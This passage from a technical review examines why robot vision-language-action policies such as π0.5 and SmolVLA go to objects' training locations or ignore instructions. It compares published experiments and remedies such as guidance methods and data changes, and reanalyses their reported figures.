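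The test does not show why the arm goes to the old object. Every training task in LIBERO-Spatial involves moving a bowl. A policy could have learned to associate a particular layout with a particular bowl, which would be a visual shortcut based on the scene, or it could have learned to pick up bowls in any scene. The test can't distinguish between these explanations because removing the bowl helps in both cases.

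Even with the old object gone, the policies didn't touch the requested object in about 36% of trials, and in about 24% they touched it but didn't complete the task. The training data included no examples of the robot picking up these background objects in these scenes, which probably explains some of the incomplete attempts.

### Counterfactual action guidance

Fang and colleagues describe the problem with Bayes' rule:

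P(a | o, ℓ) ∝ P(a | o) · P(ℓ | a, o).

P(a | o) is how likely an action is given the image alone, and P(ℓ | a, o) is how well the instruction fits that action. Suppose a policy has nearly always picked up the bowl in a particular scene, so the image alone gives the bowl a probability of 95% and the mug 5%. The instruction is "pick up the mug", which fits a movement towards the mug ten times better than one towards the bowl. The bowl then has weight 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 and the mug 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. The instruction therefore raises the probability that the policy goes for the mug from 5% to 34%, but the bowl is still more likely.

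Their remedy, counterfactual action guidance, amplifies this effect while the robot is running. At each step it computes one action with the instruction, a_cond, and one without it, a_uncond, and combines them:

a = a_uncond + ω (a_cond − a_uncond).

With ω = 1 this is the ordinary policy. Suppose the mug is to the left, the bowl is to the right, and the instruction asks for the mug. The policy would move the gripper 4 cm to the right without the instruction and 1 cm to the right with it, so the instruction shifts the action 3 cm to the left. With ω = 1.5 the robot moves 4 − 1.5 × 3 = −0.5 cm, or 0.5 cm to the left, and with ω = 3 it moves 5 cm to the left. If the instruction makes no difference to the action, no value of ω helps. If the policy was already moving correctly, a large ω makes it overshoot, which fits Fang and colleagues' finding that too much guidance makes movements less accurate.

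The action without the instruction can come from the same policy with the text left out, or from a separate model trained on images only. The separate model usually worked better. It raised π0.5's reach rate on LIBERO-CF from 30.8% to 46.3% and its success rate from 13.2% to 21.7%. Completions of the old task fell by more than success rose, from 60.9% to 36.2%, so guidance often stopped the policy from doing the old task without getting it to complete the new one. For π0, the success rate rose by less than a percentage point, while completions of the old task fell from 45.0% to 25.8%.

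On a real arm, guidance raised π0.5's reach rate by 9.4 points and its success by 17.2 points on average. The training data had 20 demonstrations of one task per scene and at most one of each alternative. For four of the alternative tasks, the researchers also varied this number, with ten trials per task:

| Demonstrations of each alternative task | π0.5 | π0.5 with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
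| 1 | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 2 | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

Two demonstrations (the dominant task had 20) helped more than guidance alone. They teach the policy the movement and also that the scene allows more than one task, so this result supports both the coverage and the shortcut explanations.

Guidance relies on the policy having one clear habitual action for an image, which can then be subtracted. Guo and colleagues applied a similar method to a π0.5 trained on 16 tasks in closely matched scenes. With ω = 1.5, the score for attempting the right thing fell from 93.6% to 43.6%, even on instructions seen in training. They suggest that when 16 tasks are possible, the action predicted without language is a guess, so the difference between it and the action predicted with language is mostly noise. Zhang and colleagues found that the π models often respond to an object's name by going to the object's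 old place, so guidance can also amplify the wrong response to a word.

### Training policies to use the instruction

Lian and colleagues try to prevent the habit during training. LangForce adds 64 learned tokens to the backbone, and only these tokens pass information to the part of the network that generates actions. The backbone reads its input in order, so tokens placed before the instruction can draw only on the image, while tokens placed after it can draw on both. Training uses both arrangements and adds a reward based on the log-likelihood ratio

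log [π(a | o, ℓ) / p(a | o)] = log p(ℓ | a, o) − log p(ℓ | o).

The ratio is high when the action gives information about the instruction that the image doesn't. In practice, training favors action tokens that make the instruction easier to predict. The trained policy uses only the arrangement that puts the instruction first, so it runs no slower.

LangForce raised average success on four SimplerEnv tasks from 55.2% to 66.5%, and the added tokens alone accounted for only 2.3 points of the gain. In a real scene with four vegetables, success rose from 71 of 120 trials to 97. Both results measure overall success, so they don't show how often the robot had been going for the wrong object.

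One of Lian and colleagues' own experiments also limits the claim that policies ignore language. They trained a policy on the Bridge and RT-1 data without instructions, and its training loss was 0.13, compared with 0.08 for a policy trained with instructions. They take this as a sign that visual shortcuts exist even in varied data. But the policy trained without instructions had almost no success in SimplerEnv, while the one trained with them succeeded in 55.2% of trials. This means that, on these data, the second policy had learned to use the instructions to a considerable degree.

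In *CAST*, Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025) change the data instead of the objective. They show a vision-language model a moment from an existing recording and ask what else the robot could have done there. If the robot was putting corn in a pot and a plate was nearby, the answer might be "put the corn on the plate". A second policy, trained to follow simple commands such as "move the corn to the plate", then generates the movement. The same image now appears with several instructions and a different action for each, so the instruction carries more information about the action.

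The researchers generated 500,000 such examples from 60,000 Bridge recordings. On a real arm with several objects in view, the policy trained on them succeeded about twice as often as one trained on the original data. The two did equally well when there were no distracting objects. This is good evidence that the method improved the choice of task, since better grasping would have helped in both conditions. However, the original policy often wavered between two plausible actions rather than confidently carrying out a memorised one.

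Adding demonstrations worked less well for Hou and Zhao. Fine-tuning π0.5 on one new task raised success on that task from 3.75% to 90%. With five new tasks and one original task in the training set, success on the new tasks rose from 0% to 28%, but it reached only 4% when the training set included all 40 original tasks. They tested each task only five or ten times, and they trained on a single graphics card with small batches, so a larger training run might do better.

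### When the scene can't reveal the task

If visual shortcuts are the cause, a policy should follow instructions in scenes where the image doesn't reveal the task. Xie and Alanwar kept the starting scene fixed and gave OpenVLA-OFT the instruction for another task that was possible there. On LIBERO-Goal, whose scenes don't reveal the task, the policy carried out the new instruction in 97% of trials. On LIBERO-Object, whose scenes do, it carried out the new instruction in 0% to 1% of trials and the scene's usual task in nearly all the rest. A single model trained on all the suites had similar rates, 98% and 0%, so the cause can't be a general inability to read instructions.

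However, the LIBERO-Object test was harder than the LIBERO-Goal test. It paired instructions with scenes that had never occurred together in training, whereas every instruction in the LIBERO-Goal test had appeared with its scene. This difference in training data could explain part of the gap. The shortcut explanation also fits π0.5 less well, since on LIBERO-Object the model completed the new task in 28% of trials, the old one in 30% and neither in 42%.

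RoboFollow separates the two factors. It has 75 training tasks in six starting scenes, with a scene entropy of 3.78 bits, so the starting image gives little information about the task. Its intent score measures whether the robot attempts the right object, relation or path, even if it fails to carry out the movement. π0.5's average intent score is 92% on trained instructions and 15% when the instruction is blank, so it depends on the words. Guo and colleagues then kept the layouts and recombined familiar words into new instructions that required only movements the robot had practised. π0.5's intent score fell to 39%, and π0's score on spatial-relation tasks fell from 98.2% to 4.1%.

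A shortcut from scene to task can't explain these failures, because the scenes allowed many tasks. The policies seem to have learned each instruction as a label for one trained routine, so a new combination of words had no routine attached. In a smaller experiment with 16 tasks, doubling the demonstrations per task raised π0.5's score on new instructions only from 33.5% to 37.8%. The policy with LangForce scored lower on new instructions than the comparable policy without it, at 18.6% against 31.1%.

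Xie and Alanwar also tested whether a visual cue that perfectly predicts the task is enough to create a shortcut. They fine-tuned OpenVLA on LIBERO-Goal with a coloured square in the corner of every third-person image. Each task had its own colour, so the square identified the task in every training frame, but the policy didn't learn to use it. When the square indicated one task and the instruction another, the policy followed the instruction in 92% of trials, compared with 93% for a policy trained without squares. When the instruction was unreadable, it did the task indicated by the square only 7% to 8% of the time.

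Xie and Alanwar's explanation is that OpenVLA could already connect instructions to actions before fine-tuning, so the square added nothing. This can't fully explain the result, since π0 also had earlier robot training and still followed a false camera view. The kind of cue may matter, because a policy must account for the camera view to aim its movements but can ignore a small square in the corner.

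## Moved objects and the pull of the training location

π0.5 depends on the words of its instructions but often responds to them wrongly. One reason is the instruction shortcut, in which an object's name recalls the place where it stood in training. Zhang and colleagues isolated this shortcut by comparing six policies on five LIBERO-Object tasks, in which the robot puts a named grocery item in a basket. They recorded where the gripper first closed, so a trial counted as a reach even if the robot then dropped the item.

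### Where the gripper first closes

The researchers used two kinds of change from LIBERO-PRO. In the position test, they swapped the positions of the requested item and another item but kept the instruction. In the task test, they kept the scene unchanged but gave the training instruction for a different item on the table, choosing scenes where that item was away from its own training location. The arm could therefore go to the requested item, to that item's training location, or to the location of the item the robot had picked up in this scene during training.

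The table shows where the gripper first closed, as a percentage of trials. OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA had 100 trials each, and the others had 200 each. TurboVLA is a policy built to run quickly on a consumer graphics card.

| Policy | Position test: training place | Position test: requested item | Task test: place of the scene's usual item | Task test: requested item's training place | Task test: requested item |
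|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 100 | 0 | 83.5 | 15 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 99.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0 |
| π0 | 98.5 | 0 | 0 | 98.5 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 60.5 | 21 | 18 | 78.5 | 1 |

When the target object was moved, five of the six policies still went to its training location almost every time. The position test can't show whether they were following the scene or the instruction, because both point to that location. The task test separates the two cues by changing the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA mostly carried on with the scene's usual task. π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5 changed destination with the instruction, but they went to the named object's training location instead of to the object itself.

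The OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA models in this comparison had trained on LIBERO-Object alone, where the scene identifies the task, so training did little to make them use the instruction. This is probably only part of the explanation, because SmolVLA used one model for all suites and still mostly followed the scene. An OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four suites also never reached the requested item in LIBERO-PRO's full task test for LIBERO-Object.

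The pull of the training location is much stronger in LIBERO-Object than elsewhere. In LIBERO-Spatial, each of the six policies first closed its gripper on the moved bowl in 71% to 90% of trials, although none completed the task in more than 45%. Policies are also less likely to reach an object that has moved farther. Zhang and colleagues moved three objects in LIBERO-Goal to new places and left the old places empty. π0.5 reached every target moved less than 20 cm, 55% of those moved 20 to 30 cm, and 24% of those moved more than 30 cm. π0 reached 42.5% of the targets moved less than 20 cm and none of those moved farther.

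A possible reason is that vision mainly corrects the last part of a movement. In π0.5, the action tokens attend more to the object when the gripper is near it, especially through the wrist camera. If the arm starts toward the object's old location and the object has moved only a short distance, these corrections can still bring the gripper to it, but they usually can't when the object has moved 30 cm.

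### A false cue in the words

When π0 moves to the butter's training location because the instruction contains the word "butter", it relies on a spurious correlation between a word and a location. This correlation isn't visual, since the image shows where the butter actually is.

The inequality from *APT* also holds with the roles of image and instruction exchanged. Write q for the place to which the arm should go, ℓ for the instruction and o for the images. What the images add to the choice of place, once the instruction is known, is

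I(q; o | ℓ) = H(q | ℓ) − H(q | o, ℓ) ≤ H(q | ℓ).

If the butter is always in the same place when the robot is told to fetch it, H(q | ℓ) is zero and the policy can fit the training data without finding the butter in the image. If the butter were equally often in each of four places, the instruction would leave two bits of uncertainty about its location, which only the image could resolve. Starting positions vary slightly within each LIBERO task, so the policy still needs vision to place the gripper accurately, which fits the local corrections above.

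The remedies for visual shortcuts don't address the correlation between an object's name and its location in training. Adding new backgrounds and camera angles doesn't change that correlation. Task scrubbing makes the policy rely more on the instruction, but the policy can do that by recalling a location from the object's name.

### Attention to the named object

A policy that returns to an object's training location might have lost the ability to find the object. To test this, Zhang and colleagues measured the attention from the tokens of an object's name to the image patches that show the object. They divided this by the average for all patches, so a value of 1 means the object's patches get average attention. They moved nine objects to six new places each and compared three stages of each model: the original vision-language model, the version with general robot training, and the version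 fine-tuned on LIBERO.

In PaliGemma, the backbone that π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 all started from, attention from an object's name follows the object when it is moved. After general robot training, π0.5 still does this, but in π0 and π0-FAST the attention at the object's new place falls below the image average. All three models were then trained on the same LIBERO demonstrations, so LIBERO can't explain the difference.

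After fine-tuning, π0.5's attention to a moved object is 6.4 times the image average when the instruction names that object and 1.3 times when it names another object. For π0, the two values are 0.79 and 0.85. For OpenVLA-OFT, they are 1.50 and 1.43, so its attention to an object hardly depends on whether the instruction names it.

π0.5 therefore often identifies the right object in the image while the arm goes somewhere else. Its attention isn't entirely free of the old association either. In the task test, the requested item's name attended to that item at 4.5 times the average, but also to whatever stood at the item's training place at 2.3 times.

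*Encoded but Not in Control* had already found that π0.5's features retain the identity of the target. The attention measurements show that the model can also locate it. But neither finding shows whether this information affects the movement, so the researchers had to intervene in the network to find out.

### Two routes from the instruction to the action

In π0.5, the instruction can influence the action tokens through two pathways. In the first, which Zhang and colleagues call the grounding pathway, image tokens attend to the instruction, which marks the named object in the image, and the action tokens then attend to the image tokens. In the second, the direct pathway, the action tokens attend to the instruction tokens themselves. They blocked each pathway with attention masks in every layer and left the images and the instruction unchanged.

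They repeated the position test with these masks and used a stricter count of reaches. In two of the five tasks, the moved item stood on a place where other tasks had their targets, so a robot could close on it out of habit. The strict count leaves those reaches out. All figures are out of 200 trials:

| Condition | Strict reaches | First closes at the training place | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
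| Nothing blocked | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Image tokens can't read the instruction | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Action tokens can't read the instruction | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both blocked | 4 | 86 | 8 |

Blocking the grounding pathway eliminated all 29 of π0.5's reaches. Blocking the direct pathway more than doubled them and nearly halved the returns to the training location. This suggests that π0.5 does use its ability to find the object, but a stronger influence from the same instruction usually overrides it. When the two ambiguous tasks are included, blocking the direct pathway raises the number of reaches from 43 to 104, which is why successes can exceed the strict count.

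In unchanged scenes, π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 trials with the direct pathway blocked. In a larger repeat, it reached the object in 249 of 250 trials with that pathway blocked, and in 213 of 250 with the grounding pathway blocked instead. Either pathway is usually enough when the object is in its training location, so ordinary LIBERO scores can't show which one a policy depends on.

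The direct pathway can carry a specific location. In one experiment, the scene's task was to fetch the orange juice, but the action tokens read the instruction for a different item and the image tokens read no instruction. The gripper first closed at that other item's training location in all 50 trials, compared with 30 of 50 when the action tokens read no instruction either. In a similar experiment with alphabet soup, the other item's instruction did not have this effect. It reduced returns to the soup's old location from 29 of 50 to nine, the same reduction as removing the instruction.

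*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* had made a coarser change of this kind, replacing the backbone features that π0.5 computed under one instruction with those from another task. The arm went to the other task's object. Because those features combine both routes, the experiment shows that the instruction selects the movement but doesn't show how.

The pull comes partly from the images, which must prompt a habitual movement on their own. With both routes blocked, no part of the instruction can reach the action tokens, yet π0.5 still first closed its gripper at one of the suite's two target places in 160 of 200 trials. The pull also doesn't come from the object's name tokens alone. When the researchers blocked the action tokens from reading the name but not the rest of the instruction, strict reaches stayed at 30, probably because tokens exchange information in the backbone and the other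 instruction tokens had already absorbed the name's meaning.

π0 behaves differently. With its direct pathway blocked, it still first closed at the training place in 198 of 200 trials. Since its name attention doesn't follow moved objects either, there seems to be little grounding for the block to release.

### Pathway-separated guidance

The opposite effects of the two masks suggest a correction that needs no retraining. At each of π0.5's ten flow-matching steps, pathway-separated guidance computes the usual velocity v and also the velocity with each pathway blocked. The differences measure the two influences:

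v_g = v − v[image tokens can't read object names],

v_d = v − v[action tokens can't read the instruction].

The method then replaces v with

ṽ = v + a v_g − b v_d,

where a strengthens grounding and b weakens the direct influence. Zhang and colleagues use a = 5 and b = 1. With b = 1, the direct influence cancels completely. The correction applies to the arm's movement and leaves the gripper command alone.

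Suppose positive velocities point towards a moved object and negative ones towards its old place. Without any instruction, the policy would move at −0.5. Grounding adds 1 and the direct pathway adds −2.5, so the ordinary policy moves at −2, towards the old place. Removing the direct pathway's contribution gives 0.5, a weak movement towards the object. Also adding five times the grounding contribution gives 0.5 + 5 × 1 = 5.5.

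Counterfactual action guidance, by contrast, amplifies the whole effect of the instruction. Here that effect is −1.5, so a guidance scale of 1.5 gives −0.5 + 1.5 × (−1.5) = −2.75, and the arm moves toward the training location faster than it would without guidance. The example assumes that the influences add up, which may not be true in a real network.

The table compares the two methods, in percent. The last column averages three of LIBERO-CF's four groups of tasks.

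| Policy | Success, unchanged LIBERO | Reach rate, moved LIBERO-Object items | Success, moved LIBERO-Object items | Success, moved objects in three suites | Reach rate, LIBERO-CF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.7 | 22.0 | 16.6 | 31.7 | 17.7 |
| With counterfactual action guidance | 87.7 | 26.6 | 16.4 | 29.6 | 24.7 |
| With pathway-separated guidance | 95.2 | 52.6 | 40.8 | 44.7 | 30.9 |

Success on moved LIBERO-Object items more than doubled without new training. This is good evidence that, in some of these failures, the policy could already make the movements and needed only a better destination. The researchers chose a and b partly using tasks that also appear in these results, but success still rose from 13.9% to 28.2% on trials that shared neither a task nor a starting state with that selection.

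Counterfactual action guidance, which acts on the whole instruction, strengthened the pull toward the training location for some items. It reduced reaches for the moved alphabet soup from 21 of 50 to 5, and most of the gripper's first closes were on the butter, which now stood in the soup's old place. Pathway-separated guidance raised reaches for the soup to 42. For the orange juice, however, counterfactual action guidance also helped, raising reaches from 14 of 50 to 47. Its effect seems to depend on whether the policy is drawn more strongly to the item itself or to its training location.

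The effect of pathway-separated guidance varied just as widely between items. Nearly all of its gain in reaches came from five of the ten items: the soup, butter, milk, chocolate pudding and orange juice. Reaches for the milk rose from zero to 46 in 50 trials, while reaches for the BBQ sauce stayed at zero. The BBQ sauce's own name drew less attention to it than another item's name did, so the guidance had no reliable signal to amplify. The arm could physically reach the moved BBQ sauce, since a version of π0.5 fine-tuned for another guidance method, RSS, did so in 98% of trials. On π0, where names draw only weak attention to their items throughout, pathway-separated guidance produced only six reaches in 500 trials and no successes.

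Reaching the object is only part of the task. With guidance, π0.5 reached the moved orange juice every time but put it in the basket in only 14% of trials. In another test, on LIBERO-Goal objects moved more than 30 cm, Zhang and colleagues replaced the grounding signal with a push towards the target's true position. This raised the reach rate from 50% to 81%, but success only from 13% to 18%. At those distances, the policy often fails even when it is steered to the right place, possibly because the training data include few grasps and placements from such positions.

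Guidance makes each query to the policy take about 50% longer, and it lowered success on LIBERO-Plus layout changes from 85.8% to 82.5%.

### Copying one task's activations into another

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) argue more broadly that fine-tuned VLA policies carry out movements tied to absolute positions in the workspace. To test this, they recorded π0.5's activations during one task, then ran the policy on a second task with that task's own scene and instruction. At every step, they replaced the activations in layers 16 and 17 of the action expert with the recorded ones.

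In 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, the robot's actions then resembled those of the recorded task more than those of the current task. The robot completed the instructed task in only 2.6% of episodes. The same kind of test on SmolVLA redirected the robot in 52.1% of 720 episodes.

However, π0.5's action expert has 18 layers, numbered from zero, so layer 17 is the last. Everything that the new scene contributes has to pass through this layer's output, and the overwrite replaces that output completely. The predicted velocities are then those of the recorded run, whatever the cameras show. If ε_new and ε_rec are the starting noise in the new and recorded runs, the new action is

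a_new = ε_new + (a_rec − ε_rec).

Grant and colleagues confirmed that using the same noise in both runs reproduces the recorded action exactly. The simulated experiments used fresh noise, which changes individual actions but does not shift them consistently in any one direction.

The new scene therefore can't affect the output, so even a policy that located every object perfectly by sight would produce much the same figure. The 99.6% shows that the last layers encode the upcoming movement, as they do in any such network, but not that π0.5 normally ignores where objects are. This also explains why the result didn't change when Grant and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on a tenth of the data.

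The measure is also rather loose. When the researchers shuffled the recorded steps, 87% of episodes still counted as following the recorded task. The robot can't have been reproducing the original movement in those episodes, so the measure must partly reflect the general direction of the actions.

In a milder version of the experiment, Grant and colleagues let some information from the live scene through by mixing live and recorded activations in the two layers. With a quarter recorded, four of 35 episodes followed the recorded task, and with half recorded, 34 of 35 did. The second result is weaker evidence that the recorded movement easily dominates than it may appear, because the mixing happens twice. If layer 17 mostly passes on its input, half recorded in each layer leaves only 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the live signal, while a quarter recorded leaves 0.75 × 0.75 = 56%. In both cases, most episodes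 followed the larger signal.

The comparison with SmolVLA is uneven for a similar reason. In SmolVLA, the researchers could replace only the output of one component in each layer, so the rest of the live signal remained. They attribute its lower figure of 52.1% to the way its backbone and action expert alternate, but the weaker intervention could explain it just as well. That figure also combines two experiments. Copying into the action expert redirected 78.6% of episodes, while copying into the backbone redirected 25.6%.

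Grant and colleagues repeated the test on a real UR10e arm, with a π0.5 fine-tuned on seven tabletop tasks, and this time reused the recorded noise. The arm did the recorded task instead of the instructed one in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. They then moved the recorded task's object by 10 to 15 cm. In all 50 trials, the gripper closed and released at the recorded place, sometimes on empty air and sometimes on another block, as it would if the arm were replaying a recording.

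The control without copied activations is more informative. In it, the same policy received the ordinary instruction and reached the moved object. This is evidence that the policy's movements are not fixed to absolute positions, at least for shifts of 10 to 15 cm. It is also consistent with the results in LIBERO-Goal, where π0.5 always reached objects that had been moved less than 20 cm.

Another of their experiments reveals more about what the instruction does, because it changes the backbone early and leaves the rest of the network running. They replaced the instruction with meaningless filler words, then added a single direction, computed from the true instruction, to the features in layer 2 of the backbone. π0.5 completed the intended task in 113 of 150 episodes, compared with 12 with the filler alone and 6 with a random direction of the same size. So an early signal from the instruction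 is enough to select a task, but because the objects were in their usual places, the signal could have specified either an object or a location.

In an apparent contradiction of Zhang and colleagues, Grant and colleagues found that changing the object's name in the instruction had no significant effect on the gripper's final position in three LIBERO suites. But every LIBERO-Object task ends at the same basket, so the final position there is weak evidence of which item the arm approached first. Zhang and colleagues tested this more directly by recording the first grasp. They also used complete instructions from training, which may trigger a familiar movement more reliably than a sentence with one noun replaced.

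### Searching for features that store movements

If policies memorise movements, a sparse autoencoder might help find the features that store them. This small network rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as an object or a stage of the movement.

In *Beyond Task Success*, Mai, Zhu and Do (2026) use this method to sort features into three classes. Memorised features respond to particular episodes, objects or short fragments of a movement. Reactive features respond to the current situation, such as a grasp, across many episodes. Predictive features carry information about what will happen next. To assign the labels, Mai and colleagues compute seven statistics for each feature, including the share of episodes in which it is active and how well it predicts the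 following actions, and train a simple classifier on examples checked by hand.

In LIBERO-Object, a feature that responds only to the butter might help the policy recognise butter, or it might store the route to the butter's training location. Both kinds of feature would be active in the same training episodes, so those episodes alone can't show whether the label "memorised" fits. Moving the butter would distinguish the two, especially if the researchers also switched the feature off and observed where the arm went.

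However, switching off single features may not reveal much. Grant and colleagues tested thousands of feature-task combinations, and switching off the feature had no effect on success in 54% of the combinations in π0.5 and 92% in OpenVLA-OFT. They take this as a sign that several features carry the same information.

They also found that π0.5's action expert needs features that track the exact moment within a movement. π0.5 normally succeeded in 89.9% of trials. When they replaced the action expert's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, computed separately for each action token, it still succeeded in 81.3%. When the autoencoder worked from an average over the whole action chunk, success fell to 3.3%, even though the averaged version preserved over 95% of the variation it was trained to reproduce. An autoencoder can therefore be accurate by a standard measure and still lose information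 the robot needs to move.

### Words that trigger a direction

A policy can also learn to associate a word with a direction of movement. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) introduces a benchmark called BeTTER, which tests this association with a coffee-making task. A red and a blue object are placed one above the other, and the instruction identifies the target either by position ("top" or "bottom") or by colour. The researchers then tested the robot on combinations of instruction and arrangement that were absent from training. The robot had practised reaching both positions, so unfamiliar movements can't explain its errors.

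The table shows how often each policy grasped the correct object, in percent. Random choice would give 50%.

| Policy | "Top" | "Bottom" | "Red" | "Blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 65 | 50 | 70 | 35 |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100 | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Being-H0.5 | 100 | 30 | 95 | 45 |

GR00T-N1.6 followed every position instruction but scored only 5% on colour instructions for both colours. A policy that ignored the colour words and chose at random would be right about half the time, so the low score means that the words affected GR00T-N1.6's movements, but in the wrong way. In training, "red" had gone with a downward movement, and the policy moved down even when the red object was on top.

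This closely resembles the response to an object's name in LIBERO-Object. The test can't show whether the policy learned a direction or a place, because moving down also takes the arm to the lower object's position. Starting the arm below both objects would separate the two explanations.

Being-H0.5 instead tended to take the upper object, so it appeared to follow the instruction "top", and also "red" when the red object was the upper one. π0.5 performed closer to chance and often stopped early. The researchers suggest that the word "red" pushed π0.5 down while the image pushed it up, and that the two signals nearly cancelled. This hypothesis fits the opposed influences that Zhang and colleagues measured in the same model.

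In another BeTTER task, the robot always packed a burger first during training, then either fries or a drink. When the instruction asked for fries and then a drink, policies tended to ignore it and start with the burger. A visual cue could also mislead them about their progress. In the demonstrations, one remaining burger meant that it was time to pack the fries, so when a trial began with only one burger on the tray, the policies skipped the first step.

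## Training with the position cue removed

If an object's position varies at random in training, the policy can't infer the position from the object's name and should have to find the object in the image. Emukpere and colleagues tested this in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, which also warned about memorised motions in LIBERO. They trained SmolVLA and π0.5 on data in which the objects' positions became less and less predictable.

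### From small regions to the whole workspace

A simulated Franka Panda arm faces five objects: an apple, an orange, a Rubik's cube, a mug and a large marker. The instruction is "grasp the X", where X is one of the objects, and the policy receives images from a fixed camera and a wrist camera. In the easiest setting, each object has its own region of 4 × 6 cm. The regions grow in two further steps, and in the hardest setting every object can lie anywhere in a 35 × 50 cm workspace.

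In the easiest setting, an arm that goes to the middle of the named object's region ends up at most 3.6 cm from the object, so the policy needs vision only for a small correction. The whole workspace is 73 times as large as one of these regions. If the object can be anywhere in the workspace, its name leaves log₂ 73 ≈ 6.2 more bits of uncertainty about its position at the same precision, which only the images can resolve.

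The study measures how often the robot grasps the requested object (correct grasp), grasps any object at all (any-object grasp), and gets its gripper to the requested object, with or without a grasp (reach). SmolVLA made correct grasps in 90% of trials with the smallest regions. The table gives percentages for the other settings, each with a smaller and a larger training set.

| Policy and placement | Demonstrations | Correct grasp | Any-object grasp | Reach |
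|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, medium regions | 500 → 1,000 | 37 → 42 | 48 → 54 | 93 → 100 |
| SmolVLA, large regions | 1,000 → 5,000 | 41 → 48 | 50 → 55 | 100 → 100 |
| SmolVLA, whole workspace | 10,000 → 100,000 | 2 → 1 | 12 → 10 | 4 → 4 |
| π0.5, large regions | 1,000 → 5,000 | 10 → 18 | 11 → 22 | 60 → 67 |
| π0.5, whole workspace | 10,000 → 100,000 | 4 → 6 | 13 → 15 | 11 → 16 |

With the smaller training sets, SmolVLA does slightly better in large regions (41%) than in medium ones (37%), but it also had twice as many demonstrations for the large regions. With 1,000 demonstrations in each setting, the rates are 42% in large regions and 41% in medium ones.

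In the medium and large regions, SmolVLA nearly always reached the requested object but grasped something in only about half the trials. Most of the failures there were therefore failures to grasp, as Emukpere and colleagues also conclude. When SmolVLA did grasp an object, it was usually the right one, but this is weak evidence of grounding because each object still had its own region, and its name still indicated roughly where to go.

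π0.5 did much worse than SmolVLA in the large regions, with 10% correct grasps against 41% for the same number of demonstrations. Since π0.5 is the stronger policy on most other benchmarks, the training settings may not have suited it.

### Objects in unfamiliar regions

In another experiment, Emukpere and colleagues used the smallest regions again and left some object-region pairings out of the training data, though every object and every region still appeared in it. A test might put the mug in a region where only other objects had stood, so the robot had practised reaching that region and grasping the mug, but not grasping the mug there.

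Correct grasps fell from 44% on the trained pairings to 0% on the held-out ones, and correct reaches fell from 100% to 2%. An arm that went to one of the five objects at random would reach the right one in about 20% of trials, so a rate of 2% means that something steered the arm away from the requested object. The most likely cause is a learned link between the object's name and the regions where it appeared in training, the same kind of link that sends released policies back to an object's training location.

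The policy still grasped other objects in some of the held-out trials, which fits the researchers' interpretation that it can still grasp but fails at grounding. Unfamiliar movements probably don't explain the failures, because the arm had practised reaching every region.

### When objects can be anywhere

Emukpere and colleagues interpret the failures in the whole workspace the same way, but the evidence there is weaker. With 10,000 demonstrations, SmolVLA grasped the right object in 2% of trials and any object in 12%. Choosing at random among five objects would make about a fifth of those grasps correct, or 2.4% of trials, so SmolVLA shows no sign of grounding. But its main problem was that it grasped nothing in 88% of trials, and it would have failed in those even if every grasp it made had been of the right object.

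The researchers then reduced the number of objects, again using SmolVLA with 10,000 demonstrations and random positions. The results are in percent:

| Measure | 1 object | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects | 5 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct grasp | 15 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Any-object grasp | 24 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 12 |
| Reach | 38 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

They take the rise to 15% with a single object as confirmation that failures with several objects come from choosing the target, not from carrying out the grasp. However, the arm did not reach the object in 62% of the single-object trials. With no target to choose, SmolVLA must have had trouble locating the object or moving to it.

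Adding a second object also cut any-object grasps from 24% to 4%. A policy that could find and grasp objects but ignored their names would have picked up the wrong one in about half of its grasps, and any-object grasps would have stayed near 24%. One possible reason for the drop is that the policy plans a new action chunk every few steps. If the instruction doesn't determine which object the policy targets, one chunk may move the arm toward the apple and the next toward the mug, and the arm may reach neither.

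Any-object grasps were more common with five objects on the table than with two. Emukpere and colleagues suggest that the arm makes much the same movement whatever the instruction and is more likely to bump into something when the table is fuller. If so, many of those grasps were accidental and aren't evidence that the grasping skill survived.

The gap between correct and any-object grasps is also an imperfect measure of how often the policy chose the wrong object. With one object on the table there is no wrong object to grasp, yet the rates were 15% for correct grasps and 24% for grasps of any object. The correct-grasp measure must therefore be stricter in some other way, which may also explain part of the gap in the other settings.

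The whole-workspace test draws object positions the same way as the training data, so distribution shift didn't cause these failures. A shortcut from name to position can't explain them either, because an object's name carried no information about its position. Without this cue, SmolVLA could no longer guess where to go, but it didn't learn to find the object by sight instead. π0.5 may have learned to do so a little, since 30% to 40% of its grasps in this test were of the right object, compared with the 20% expected by chance. However, it also rarely grasped anything.

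### Ten times as many demonstrations

Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 100,000 demonstrations didn't help SmolVLA in the whole workspace, and it raised π0.5's correct grasps only from 4% to 6%. If the five instructions were equally common, the requested object appeared in each square centimetre of the workspace about 11 times in the larger set, so a lack of target positions is unlikely to explain the poor results. Arrangements of all five objects would still almost never repeat, so the policy had to learn to disregard the other four.

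The training procedure may have limited the benefit of the extra data. By default, training ran for 30,000 updates of 128 samples each, or 3.84 million samples. The full set has about ten million images from two cameras, or five million timesteps. At the default length, a policy would complete less than one pass through the large set but nearly eight through the small one. The comparison would then test the effect of more varied data without increasing the amount of training.

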